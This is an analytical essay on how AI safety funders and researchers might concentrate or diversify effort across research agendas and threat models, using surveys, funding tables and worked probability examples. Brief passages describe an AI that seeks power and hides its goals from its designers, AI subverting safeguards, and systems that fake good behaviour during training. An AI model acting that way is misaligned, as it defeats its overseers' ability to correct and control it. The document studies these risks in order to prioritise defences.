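# Concentrating or spreading effort in AI safety research under deep uncertainty

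## The choice between concentrating and spreading

AI safety research is the effort to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the third in a series of annual surveys, describes the technical side as work to keep future AI systems from having "large unintended negative effects on the world". Other people in the field study laws, institutions and international politics. Experienced researchers are few, and they disagree about which danger is most likely and which research would reduce it. The field can put most of its effort behind its best guess, or divide that effort among several guesses and do less on each.

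Funders of AI safety research both concentrate and spread their money. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, an update from the second half of 2026, the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving announced its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million for one new organisation. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes how the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its partners chose 60 projects, in fields from mathematics to economics and cognitive science, from more than 800 applications. Both awards support alignment research, which asks how to build AI that does what people intend and stays under human control. Each funder could think the other's choice reasonable, since they have different sums to give, different applicants to choose from and perhaps different beliefs about what would work. It is hard to say which of these differences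 would justify concentrating money and which would justify spreading it.

### Who decides, and what they allocate

No single authority directs the field. Foundations and government programmes decide which applicants receive money, and companies that build AI decide how much computing power ("compute") their safety teams may use. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that splits its compute among research that makes its models more capable, research that makes them safer, and service to paying customers. In Gan's reference case the shares are 50, 5 and 45 percent respectively, and any extra compute for safety has to come from the other two uses. Some companies have made promises about the split. Gan cites OpenAI's 2023 pledge to use 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to work on aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more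 capable than people, over four years.

Individual researchers also have to choose how to use their careers. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* begins with the experience of the company's alignment team, which often meets AI researchers who want to reduce catastrophic risk but do not know what technical work to do.

Grantmakers' time and calendar time limit what the field can do, as do people, money and compute. Grantmakers are the staff who examine proposals and decide which to fund. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a May 2026 recruitment post from Coefficient Giving, says that when the funder hires one fewer grantmaker, millions of dollars usually go unspent for another year. Calendar time matters because organisations need months or years to hire and grow, whatever their budgets, and some research takes longer to become useful.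 Future of Life Institute's *Optimizing AI Safety Research*, an interview from about 2017 with the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, gives the example of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do most of what people can. If AGI is five years away, researchers should perhaps keep to the most essential work, such as making AI systems more transparent, but they can do more theoretical work if it is thirty years away. Coefficient Giving now has a team that plans only for the possibility that AI transforms the world within a few years, while its other AI teams hedge across longer and shorter timelines.

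### Threat models and research agendas

A threat model is an account of how AI could cause a catastrophe, specific enough to guide research. Shah's *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment* divides it into a development model of how people come to build AGI and a risk model of how AGI then leads to disaster.

*Clarifying AI X-risk*, a 2022 post by safety researchers at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, gives a worked example. In their development model, companies reach AGI by scaling up their existing neural networks and training them further on human feedback, with few fundamental inventions. In their risk model, that training produces a system that plans towards a goal its designers did not intend. The system seeks power because power helps with almost any goal, and it hides its aims so that the designers do not correct them. Few people in a position to act understand the warning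 signs.

With such an account, researchers can see where they could intervene. For example, a reliable way to detect when an AI is concealing its goals would be very useful against a system that does so, but of little use against a small group of people who use obedient AI to seize a country, because that AI is concealing nothing from the people it serves.

A research agenda is a programme of related work meant to reduce one or more dangers. The *Shallow review* lists dozens. Researchers who work on "control" assume that an AI system is already trying to subvert its safeguards and look for ways to get useful work from it anyway. Researchers who work on "debate" have AI systems argue against each other, in the hope that true claims are easier to defend than false ones. Agendas and threat models need not match one to one, so a ranking of dangers does not directly give a ranking of research.

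### How to compare agendas

People usually compare options by expected value, which is the sum of the possible outcomes' values, each multiplied by its probability. A project with a 10 percent chance of saving 1,000 lives, and otherwise no effect, has an expected value of 100 lives, while a project certain to save 80 lives has an expected value of 80. A risk-neutral person cares only about expected value, and so picks the first project despite its 90 percent chance of failure. Most investors are not risk neutral with their savings. They accept a lower average return for a smaller chance of ruin, which is why financial advisers recommend a spread of assets.

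Someone deciding where to place a researcher or a dollar needs to know the marginal return, which is the extra good that one more researcher or dollar would do given what is already there. A vital agenda can still have a low marginal return if it already has all the people it can use or if the next grant is too small to advance it. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked 53 experts to rate 105 areas of technical safety research separately for importance and tractability. Importance meant how far solving the area's core problems would reduce the risk of severe harm. Tractability meant whether an additional $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress, which is a question about the marginal return. The survey ranked the areas by multiplying the two average ratings. The ranking is a weak guide, since the top area's averages come from only three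 ratings of importance and four of tractability.

### Risk and deep uncertainty

Calculating expected value requires probabilities, and how people get them matters. Everyone agrees on the chances with a fair die, and an insurer can estimate the frequency of house fires from long records. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished this ordinary risk from a harder situation. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), a review of climate science, summarises the harder situation as one where people can list the outcomes but have only imprecise probabilities for them.

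Under deep uncertainty, decision-makers do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or the right model. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the American policy research institute RAND, adds that they may also disagree about how to value the outcomes.

AI safety has all of these problems, including disagreement among researchers about the model. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke et al., 2021) reports the results of a 2020 questionnaire sent to 135 safety and governance researchers, of whom 75 replied. Respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, and estimated the probability that each of five scenarios, or some other scenario, was the cause. The median probability for each of the five was between 10 and 12.5 percent, and the median for "other scenarios" was the highest, at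 20 percent. Individual estimates varied widely, and every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70 percent or more. Respondents' median rating of their own confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, where 6 meant the kind of certainty one has about a fair die.

The survey is six years old, but later ones show no convergence on the probabilities. In *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, 59 people who attended a 2026 summit on existential risk estimated the chance that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses power before 2100. Their answers ran from 5 to 95 percent. Commenters objected that the organisers had drawn heavily on one circle of like-minded people, and if they were right, the field as a whole probably disagrees even more. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in rounds and can revise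 their answers after seeing those of the group. The 272 experts still disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophic outcomes were. They have no long record of past cases to check their estimates against, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) said there is no scientific way to determine the odds.

People also disagree about values. Some of the summit's attendees did not consider a permanent loss of human power a catastrophe, provided human values survived.

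### One hundred researchers and two agendas

A small example, adapted from a model in the philosopher Philip Kitcher's *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), makes the choice exact. Kitcher asked how a ruler with complete control over a country's scientists should divide them among rival methods.

A planner assigns a field's 100 researchers to two agendas, A and B, at most one of which can work. Agenda A might aim to make today's kind of neural network safe, and agenda B to do the same for a quite different design that could replace it. The Future of Life Institute's interview raised the worry that years of work on neural networks would be wasted if AGI used another architecture. With unlimited effort, A would succeed with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.2. Kitcher calls such upper limits the "intrinsic prospects" of a method. The remaining 0.3 is the probability that neither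 agenda works, however many people try.

The planner also needs to know how quickly effort brings each agenda towards its ceiling. A return function is a curve that gives an agenda's chance of success for each number of people working on it. The simplest one is a straight line. Suppose that every researcher adds the same amount to an agenda's chance, no matter how many colleagues are already there, and that 100 people are just enough to reach the ceiling. Then each researcher on A adds 0.5 ÷ 100 = 0.005 to the chance of success, and each researcher on B adds 0.2 ÷ 100 = 0.002. With n people on A and the other 100 − n on B, the chance that the field succeeds is

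0.005n + 0.002(100 − n) = 0.2 + 0.003n.

The planner can add the two agendas' chances of success because A and B cannot both succeed. If they could, the planner would have to subtract the probability that both do, to avoid counting it twice.

| Researchers on A | Researchers on B | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 75 | 25 | 0.425 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.350 |
| 25 | 75 | 0.275 |
| 0 | 100 | 0.200 |

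Each researcher who moves from B to A raises the total by 0.003, no matter how many have already moved, so the total is highest when all 100 work on A.

Under constant returns, hedging loses more than it gains. Moving fifty researchers from A to B would give the field a 0.1 chance of success through B but take away a 0.25 chance through A. Many people still find it reckless to put everyone on A, since half the time A fails and the field has nothing else. Kitcher describes a similar case, in which a community of chemists wants to know the structure of a molecule. They all use the method that everyone agrees is more likely to reveal it, but only the other method could have worked, and the chemists "are still working on the problem". Kitcher's own argument for dividing the chemists, however, relies on return functions that are not linear.

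Risk aversion is not a reason to spread researchers in the example either. An investor's returns can vary widely, so a cautious investor may accept a lower average return from a mixed portfolio in exchange for a narrower range of outcomes. In the example the field either succeeds or fails, so even a cautious planner would maximize the chance of success by putting everyone on A.

Suppose the planner does not trust these numbers, which come from two advisers who disagree. The first puts A's prospects at 0.8 and B's at 0.1, while the second puts A's at 0.2 and B's at 0.3. A planner who trusts them equally takes the averages, 0.5 and 0.2, and is back at the original problem. To prefer B, the planner would have to give the second adviser more than 87.5 percent of the weight, and would then send all 100 researchers to B. Disagreement can therefore change which agenda gets everyone, but as long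 as the planner is willing to average, it cannot make a split better than both extremes. A planner under deep uncertainty may have no defensible weights to average with, in which case this calculation cannot be done.

Landsburg (1997), in *Giving your all*, applied the same reasoning to donors, arguing that a person should give to a single cause, especially when the gift is small relative to the cause. *The one charity theorem* explains this mathematically. Over a small enough range, almost any smooth curve looks like a straight line, so a small donor faces nearly constant returns and does best to give everything to the charity with the highest marginal return. This holds even if the donor is unsure which charity that is, because they can still only act on their best estimate. The argument also applies to gifts of time. It fails when a project needs a known minimum sum to achieve anything,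 or when the gift is large enough to change the marginal return.

The second exception matters a great deal here. One researcher choosing a job may be small in the required sense, but a funder with a budget like Coefficient Giving's is not, and a planner who moves a whole field certainly is not. The hundredth person on A may add much less than the first, or the first ten may achieve nothing until others join them. Besides the straight line, the example assumes that the planner chooses once and learns nothing along the way, that the researchers are interchangeable, and that 0.5 and 0.2 are honest estimates, not inflated by enthusiasm or copied from a colleague.

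## What is scarce in AI safety now, and where it goes

The planner in the example had 100 researchers, any of whom could do either job. The real field is perhaps ten or twenty times that size, and its people are much harder to move between jobs. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese (2025) estimated that technical AI safety had about 600 full-time equivalents (two half-time workers count as one) and non-technical work, such as policy, governance and advocacy, had about 500. The estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100.

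### How many people

McAleese listed 67 active technical organisations and 49 non-technical ones, then used their staff pages, LinkedIn and published work to guess how many people in each worked on safety. The count misses anyone who does safety research in an ordinary university department or in a company team with another name. It also seems to miss people inside the listed organisations. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which McAleese estimated at 10 people, thought 18 was closer. The low figures for the big AI companies (40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI) surprised readers, and one put DeepMind's safety team above 40.

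Another reader noticed that McAleese's new estimates for past years were consistently higher than the old ones, and inferred that the latest count was probably too low as well, with the true figure 50 to 100 percent higher. McAleese replied that part of the revision came from a change of method, because the new model assumes each organisation has had its present size since it was founded. That explains some of the increase in the past estimates, but the latest count still leaves out some departments and teams, so the true figure is probably at least 600. The non-technical figure could be too high or too low. McAleese put one Cambridge centre at 25 people, but a staff member there guessed that only about a quarter of its work concerned the governance of very advanced AI.

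No comparable count for 2026 seems to exist. If technical staff kept growing at 21 percent a year and non-technical staff at about 30 percent, the rates McAleese fitted, the total reached roughly 1,400 in September 2026. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated safety staffing at the AI companies and concluded that these people might all fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred at most.

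### What they work on

McAleese's list is a crude guide to how many people work in each area, because it puts each organisation in a single category. For example, it counts all 40 people at Anthropic under interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. By this count, interpretability has 122 people, control has 11, and agent foundations, the mathematical theory of systems that pursue goals, has 8.

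In 2026 a small team used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the leading machine learning conferences, based on their titles and abstracts. The count excludes NeurIPS 2026, which had not yet taken place. The model labelled 2,328 papers, or 4.2 percent, as AI safety papers and assigned each to one of 17 topics. Interpretability had the most, with 657, followed by alignment training with 457, adversarial robustness (making models hold up against hostile inputs) with 298, and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) with 286. These four topics account for 73 percent of the safety papers. Scheming and deception, the danger at the centre of DeepMind's threat model, had 34 papers, and agent foundations had 27.

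The count leaves out preprints, workshop papers, company reports and forum posts, where a large part of safety research appears. Control, for example, had only 9 conference papers in eight years, yet Redwood Research, which pioneered it, is one of the best-funded groups in the field. Each paper was also given only one heading, so some control work may be counted under "monitoring", which had 53 papers. A paper's purpose is not always clear from its abstract, and the team admitted that the line between safety and neighbouring subjects such as fairness or factual accuracy is fuzzy. They also did not score how much each paper bears on catastrophic risk. These figures are therefore not enough to establish that scheming is neglected, though the classifier would have to be badly wrong to overturn the 19 to 1 ratio within the conferences.

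Even with a correct count of papers in each area, we would not know how valuable additional work there would be. Interpretability may have many papers because it is promising, because it is easy to publish, or because it interests people who do not worry about catastrophe.

The same data suggest that the field's funders direct only a minority of this research. Safety papers rose from 0.3 percent of accepted papers in 2019 to 8.3 percent in 2026. The team retrieved the full text of 954 of the 2026 safety papers and found a link to a known safety organisation, training programme or funder in only 150. They estimate that their search missed about a tenth of such links, too few to change the result much. Most of the growth is coming from academics and company researchers whose topics no safety funder assigned. A funder who wants a balanced field therefore has to consider what these people will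 work on anyway, and may reasonably leave interpretability to them.

### Where the money comes from

Donors gave a total of about $9 million to AI safety in 2017, according to *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving alone committed $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it is on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. Field-building means recruiting and training people and supporting the institutions they will work in.

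Manifund, a small online funding platform, lists the main philanthropic funders in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). The largest are below. Many of the numbers are estimates, and the staff figures include people in operations and communications.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff for AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | 75 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | 3 |
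| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | 18 |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | 11 |
| Astralis Foundation | unknown | $100M | 12 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | 10 |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | 2 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15M | $40M | 1 |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | 2 |

Manifund's 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving is higher than Coefficient Giving's own because it combines two of the funder's funds, one of which covers catastrophic risks more broadly. With four smaller funders included, Coefficient Giving supplied about 72 percent of the listed money in 2025 and should supply about 54 percent in 2026. The fall may be smaller than it looks, because the OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI safety grants by November, Longview's $200 million comes from a hiring page that it has since taken down, and Macroscopic's $100 million must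 also cover other causes, such as animal welfare.

The donors overlap too. Coefficient Giving's money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The Survival and Flourishing Fund used to distribute money for one donor, the investor Jaan Tallinn, but Moskovitz supplied $29 million of the $63 million in its main 2026 round. Both men also back Lightcone Commons. Each funder uses different evaluators to choose grants, so decisions about grants are less concentrated than the funding.

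There is less public money, and it usually comes in smaller grants. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which chose the 60 projects mentioned earlier, has more than £27 million from public and private sources, including $7.5 million that OpenAI announced in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. If all of it went to those 60 projects, they would average about £450,000 each. In the United States, two federal agencies, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, run AI Forge, which offers universities awards of about $1.5 million for a year's work on subjects such as interpretability and control. Governments also employ researchers directly. McAleese put the AI Security Institute at 75 people, more than any other organisation on the two lists.

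Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution is several times the size of the whole Alignment Project. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is guaranteed, and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much compute it needs. Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after the two first talked, and it is Resolution's only funder for now. Resolution wants to bring together "a critical mass of world-class researchers" who work on several connected research areas, with AI systems doing part of the reasoning. A small part of the money will go to outside research and shared infrastructure.

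This grant puts a very large sum behind one team but spreads it across a portfolio of research areas. If the team and its leader, Geoffrey Irving, manage the organisation badly, all its research will suffer, but a mistaken bet on one area need not harm the others. Conversely, sixty small grants to sixty teams would be a concentrated bet if all the teams relied on the same assumption about how AI will develop.

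### The dispute over grantmakers

Coefficient Giving says that staff time is the main limit on how much good it can do. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that only 30 to 60 people in the world work as AI safety grantmakers. Besides judging proposals, they look for gaps in the field, design organisations to fill those gaps and persuade people to found them. Coefficient Giving expects a new AI grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year. Other major funders told 80,000 Hours that they are also short of staff. Nearly all of this testimony comes from grantmakers or organisations they fund, though they are also best placed to know.

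The blogger Scott Alexander, who has evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, found the claim hard to reconcile with what he saw. When Coefficient Giving was recruiting in May 2026, he named five established organisations that he said could each make good use of another $10 million, including the AI testing groups METR and Apollo and the training programme MATS. The Survival and Flourishing Fund hires part-time evaluators who investigate for a month or two and then direct millions of dollars to groups like these. Alexander argued that if this works, Coefficient Giving could do the same, and if it doesn't, the Survival and Flourishing Fund is doing harm and ought to stop.

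Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient Giving, gave several reasons why a good organisation might still lack money. It might want to avoid depending on a single donor, and money from other donors is scarcer. It might be able to put more money to good use, but not good enough to clear Coefficient Giving's bar. It might have found a use for more money soon after its last grant, or be waiting because nobody has time to review it. Muehlhauser added that most of the new staff's time would go into strategy and creating new organisations, which takes far more work per dollar than answering applications.

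The last two explanations for the gaps, and the point about new organisations, support the claim that staff are scarce, but the explanation about the bar does not. An organisation below the bar lacks money because the funder expects to use it better elsewhere, and more grantmakers would help only if they changed the funder's mind. Alexander's argument is therefore strongest for familiar organisations with a record that an outsider can check, where a quick decision loses little accuracy, and weaker for projects that do not exist yet. Part-time evaluation also has drawbacks. The chief executive of the company that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rounds admitted that the 2026 process had caused confusion and delays, and that some applications the evaluators recommended had not gone forward.

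Later events suggest that part of the bottleneck was procedure. Coefficient Giving shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025. It took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. It will take years to learn whether the quicker decisions are worse. Coefficient Giving still says it is short of staff, although Manifund found no open positions on its careers page in mid-October. One possible reason, which Muehlhauser gave in May, is that a team can absorb only so many junior recruits before it needs more experienced managers.

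### Money and experience

Much more money may be coming. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reported that Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the company's November IPO price. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and much of the money will go to other causes, such as global health. It could also shrink before anyone gives it away. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn, Moskovitz and the donors at AI companies have much of their wealth invested in AI. If so, a crash in AI shares would hit most of the field's funders at once, and having many funders would do little to protect the field.

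Some good projects still go unfunded. One public round in 2026 received 581 applications for $1 million. Reviewers endorsed 91 of them and the round funded 33 projects, so it left at least 58 endorsed applicants without a grant. Projects that Coefficient Giving avoids for its own reasons, such as political ones, have few other sources of money. These are shortages of particular kinds of funding, and a few more independent funders could ease them fairly quickly.

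Experience takes longer to supply. Willing beginners are plentiful. Research fellowships expected to train between 2,000 and 2,500 people in 2026, more than the whole field employed a year earlier by McAleese's count, and many of them accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants. But John Teichman of MATS concluded from interviews with hiring managers that organisations have too few senior researchers to supervise beginners, so they hire only the rare juniors who can already work alone. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that government institutes have trouble keeping staff.

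The scarcest inputs are senior researchers, managers who can train others, and evaluators who can tell a good plan from a bad one. These are often the same people, since a good grantmaker usually has to know the research. Someone who leaves a laboratory to evaluate grants stops doing or supervising research there. A large grant can move these people between jobs faster than it can train new ones. Resolution plans to pay well above universities and charities, though it will not match the shares that the leading AI companies give their staff. Some of its recruits will probably come from other safety teams, and any estimate of what the grant adds should subtract the work they would have done there.

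## Several routes to one solution, and several separate dangers

A field can diversify in two ways. It can back several research agendas against the same danger, hoping that at least one works, or it can divide its people among several dangers, because preventing one catastrophe does little good if another happens. Advice to "diversify" often fails to distinguish between the two, although they require different calculations and can call for different choices.

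### When one success is enough

Suppose two agendas could each solve the same problem, each has a 0.3 chance of working, and their outcomes are independent. The field fails only if both fail, which has a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so its chance of success is 0.51. For any number of independent agendas, the chance of success is 1 minus the product of their chances of failure.

If both agendas rest on the same assumption and work exactly when it is true, adding the second leaves the chance of success at 0.3. Most real cases lie between these extremes. Suppose both agendas need an assumption that has a 0.5 chance of being true, and if it is true, each has a separate 0.6 chance of working. Each agenda alone still has a 0.3 chance, but together they have a 0.5 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.4) = 0.42 chance, and adding more agendas of this kind could never raise that above 0.5. If a field already has one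 of these agendas, adding an unrelated one with only a 0.2 chance of working would help more than adding the other, because it would bring the total to 0.44.

A shared assumption does little harm if it is probably true. If it were 95 percent likely, and each agenda still had a 0.3 chance of success overall, the chance that at least one of the two succeeded would be 0.505, compared with 0.51 if they were fully independent.

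The 0.51 chance of success assumes two fully staffed agendas, so it does not show that a field should split a fixed number of people. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that full staffing takes 100 people and that each person adds the same amount. If all 100 work on one agenda, the chance of success is 0.3. If they split evenly, each agenda has a 0.15 chance, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.28. The split does slightly worse because both agendas might succeed, and the field needs only one success. Splitting is better only if something else favours it, such as diminishing returns. Correlation matters most once a field has decided to fund a second agenda and must choose which one.

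The same arithmetic applies to safety measures that developers combine in a single AI system. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare one technique that fails 1 percent of the time with ten that each fail 10 percent of the time. If the ten fail independently, all of them fail at once in one case in ten billion. But if they always fail together, they fail in one case in ten, and the single technique is safer. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique if it fails independently of the leading ones.

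They checked seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them. Training on human ratings, training on ratings from another AI, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger system are all easy to add to the way companies already train AI. But all three are vulnerable to the same five conditions, including AI systems that learn early to fake good behaviour and tasks on which judging an answer is as hard as producing it. Debate and representation engineering, which finds and alters the patterns inside a network that stand for concepts such as honesty, make a better pair because only one condition clearly threatens both. That condition is a system that behaves well in training but generalises from it in a dangerous way.

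Dung and Mai reached these judgments by argument, without experiments, and call them exploratory. Two techniques with the same weakness may also fail on different occasions, since a deceptive system might fool one and not the other. The analysis gives good reason to suspect that failures of the three cheap techniques are strongly correlated, but it can't provide a number for the formula.

### How to check whether a portfolio is varied

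Krakovna (2017), in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, suggested comparing agendas by their assumptions, and described four ways in which these differ.

- **Similarity:** Researchers who expect future AI to resemble present systems can run experiments on present systems. Those who don't have more reason to work from first principles or to look for safer designs.
- **Level of abstraction:** To give an AI human values, researchers could write down particular ethical constraints, or they could describe a general procedure for working out what people value.
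- **Specification or learning:** Researchers could define a concept such as "low impact" directly, or have the AI learn it from human feedback.
- **Modularity:** An advanced AI might be one system trained as a whole, or many separately trained parts, some of which could check the others.

A funder can place each project on these four scales and then ask, for each assumption, which projects would still be useful if it were false. Most work on the four topics that dominate safety papers at the leading conferences studies neural networks like today's, even though the topics look varied. Some of it would probably still be useful if the architecture changed, since, as Krakovna points out, what researchers learn from testing current systems can also hold for other systems.

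By this standard, an agenda can be worth funding even if most people doubt it. Krakovna's example was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose mathematical work was controversial but relied on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring.

The scheme's weakness is that it counts assumptions without considering how likely each one is. Covering an assumption that is almost certainly false adds almost nothing, and experts disagree about which assumptions are that unlikely. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 safety experts in 2023 and early 2024. Seven expected the first human-level AI to be much like the language models of the time, and four leaned the other way. One expert, Daniel Filan, recalled that many people once expected general AI to look like AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, because it was the exciting breakthrough of its day.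 Two of the seven thought researchers should concentrate on language models regardless of how likely they were to lead to human-level AI, because nobody can study a system that does not exist yet.

The four scales also leave out assumptions about people. Sixty projects could cover every technical possibility and all still depend on AI companies being willing to use the results. Dung and Mai include this among their seven conditions as a low willingness to pay a "safety tax", the extra cost or lost performance of a safer system.

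### When every danger must be avoided

Now suppose the field faces three separate dangers, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05, any one of which would be a permanent catastrophe. Solving one does not remove the others. If they are independent, the chance of surviving is the product of the chances of avoiding each one, 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.60.

| What the field achieves | Chance of avoiding all three |
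|---|---|
| No reduction | 0.60 |
| Halves both smaller dangers | 0.65 |
| Eliminates both smaller dangers | 0.70 |
| Halves the largest danger | 0.73 |

Halving the largest danger does more good than eliminating both of the others. This is the strongest case for working on the most probable threat. It assumes only that one danger is much larger than the rest and about as easy to reduce, so it doesn't depend on attitudes to risk or on any view about how research works.

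Researchers can concentrate on one danger and still try several routes against it. Suppose two fully staffed, independent agendas each have a 0.3 chance of removing the largest danger completely. The chance that both fail is 0.49, so the danger falls from 0.3 to 0.147, about half. If both agendas rest on the same assumption and always fail together, the danger falls only to 0.21, and the chance of surviving all three dangers is 0.68 instead of 0.73.

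The most probable threat may be much harder to reduce than the others. In the example, the field should work on the two smaller dangers if the effort needed to halve both would cut the largest by less than about 19 percent. O'Brien and colleagues found eight research areas that experts rated as highly important but not tractable with $10 million. Some were in security engineering, such as controlling access to AI models, and the others concerned a deep understanding of how models work. These areas may suit a much larger funder, but their importance alone is a poor reason for a small funder to enter them.

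*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* roughly compares how much different dangers could be reduced. Experts estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would lead to a catastrophe by 2030, first with current practices and then with "pragmatic" efforts by governments and organisations. Catastrophes included events causing more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so most would not be existential. The estimate fell from about 17 percent to 7 percent for competitive races between developers, and from 18 percent to 11 percent for the concentration of power.

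Larger risks have more room to fall, and the study's design could not separate this effect from tractability. But this effect cannot explain the difference between these two risks, because concentration of power started slightly higher and fell less. The comparison is still only suggestive, because the margins of error overlap heavily and "pragmatic efforts" include much more than adding a few researchers.

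A smaller danger can also deserve priority when the largest one already gets enough attention, including from institutions outside the field. One respondent to *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* thought national security agencies would probably deal with AI-enabled bioterrorism in the near term. The respondent therefore wanted the field to focus less on bioterrorism than on the risk of an authoritarian state, which those agencies might help to create.

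Some work may help against several dangers at once. In the example, an agenda that cut all three dangers by about 35 percent would be as good as halving the largest. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* points out that one AI model can help people carry out cyberattacks, spread disinformation and develop weapons, so securing the model or filtering its output could reduce many risks together. In *An Introduction to the AI Alignment Landscape*, an unfinished draft from several years ago, Nanda calls such work "robustly good" and gives interpretability as an example. People can agree that it is useful without agreeing on how a disaster would happen. Nanda, who was working on interpretability by then, also warned that the arguments for such work are less rigorous and that it could still do more harm than good. Because it is easy to claim that an agenda helps with everything,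 a funder should ask how much it would reduce each danger.

Broad work is more attractive if the dangers have a common cause. In 18 of the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), participants thought that automating AI research would amplify all other risks from AI. Slowing or supervising that automation might therefore reduce risk more than work on any single danger would.

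The product formula is also unreliable when dangers share causes. If the smaller dangers arise only in futures where the largest one strikes anyway, reducing them saves no one. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes the opposite possibility, in which smaller, connected disruptions gradually weaken economies and political institutions until society cannot recover. A harm that looks minor on its own could then make the largest danger more likely, and its probability alone would understate the value of preventing it.

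### What experts believe

The argument for working on the most probable threat is of little use when researchers cannot agree which threat that is. The five scenarios in the 2020 survey by Clarke and colleagues had almost equal median probabilities, but few respondents thought them equally likely. 77 percent of respondents gave at least one scenario a probability of 5 percent or less, and 51 percent gave at least two scenarios a probability that low.

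The results also depend on how people group the scenarios. Three of the five involved misaligned AI systems taking control, and the median respondent gave those three a combined probability of 50 percent. None of the three looks more likely than the other two scenarios when listed separately, but together they are clearly more likely than either. When setting priorities, it is useful to group scenarios that the same work would help prevent. If one agenda would help against all three takeover scenarios, a funder should add their probabilities, but if each needs different research, the combined figure exaggerates what any one agenda could do. Another problem, which Clarke and colleagues acknowledged, is that the scenarios may not have been mutually exclusive.

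More recent surveys asked about different harms and recruited different people, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

| Survey | Respondents | Question | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | 272 experts, late 2025 | Which three of 24 risks concern you most over five years? | Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8 percent |
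| *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* | 59 summit attendees, February 2026 | Which risks should get more or fewer resources? | 43 wanted more for AI-enabled takeover by people |

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, concentration of power, disinformation, the loss of a shared sense of reality, and dangerous AI capabilities followed closely, each chosen by 21 to 24 percent of experts. The severity ratings were even closer, with the five highest averages between 3.44 and 3.49 on a five-point scale. No danger in that list stands out the way the largest one does in the example.

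The summit attendees rated whether each danger should get more or fewer resources than it does now, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Their average was +0.78 for AI-enabled takeover by people and −0.14 for takeover by misaligned AI. Some said they had favoured whatever seemed most neglected, so the lower score does not mean that attendees thought misaligned AI was the smaller danger. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more resources for work on misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards fewer. One commenter found the question confusing because some people may have imagined a growing budget and others a fixed one.

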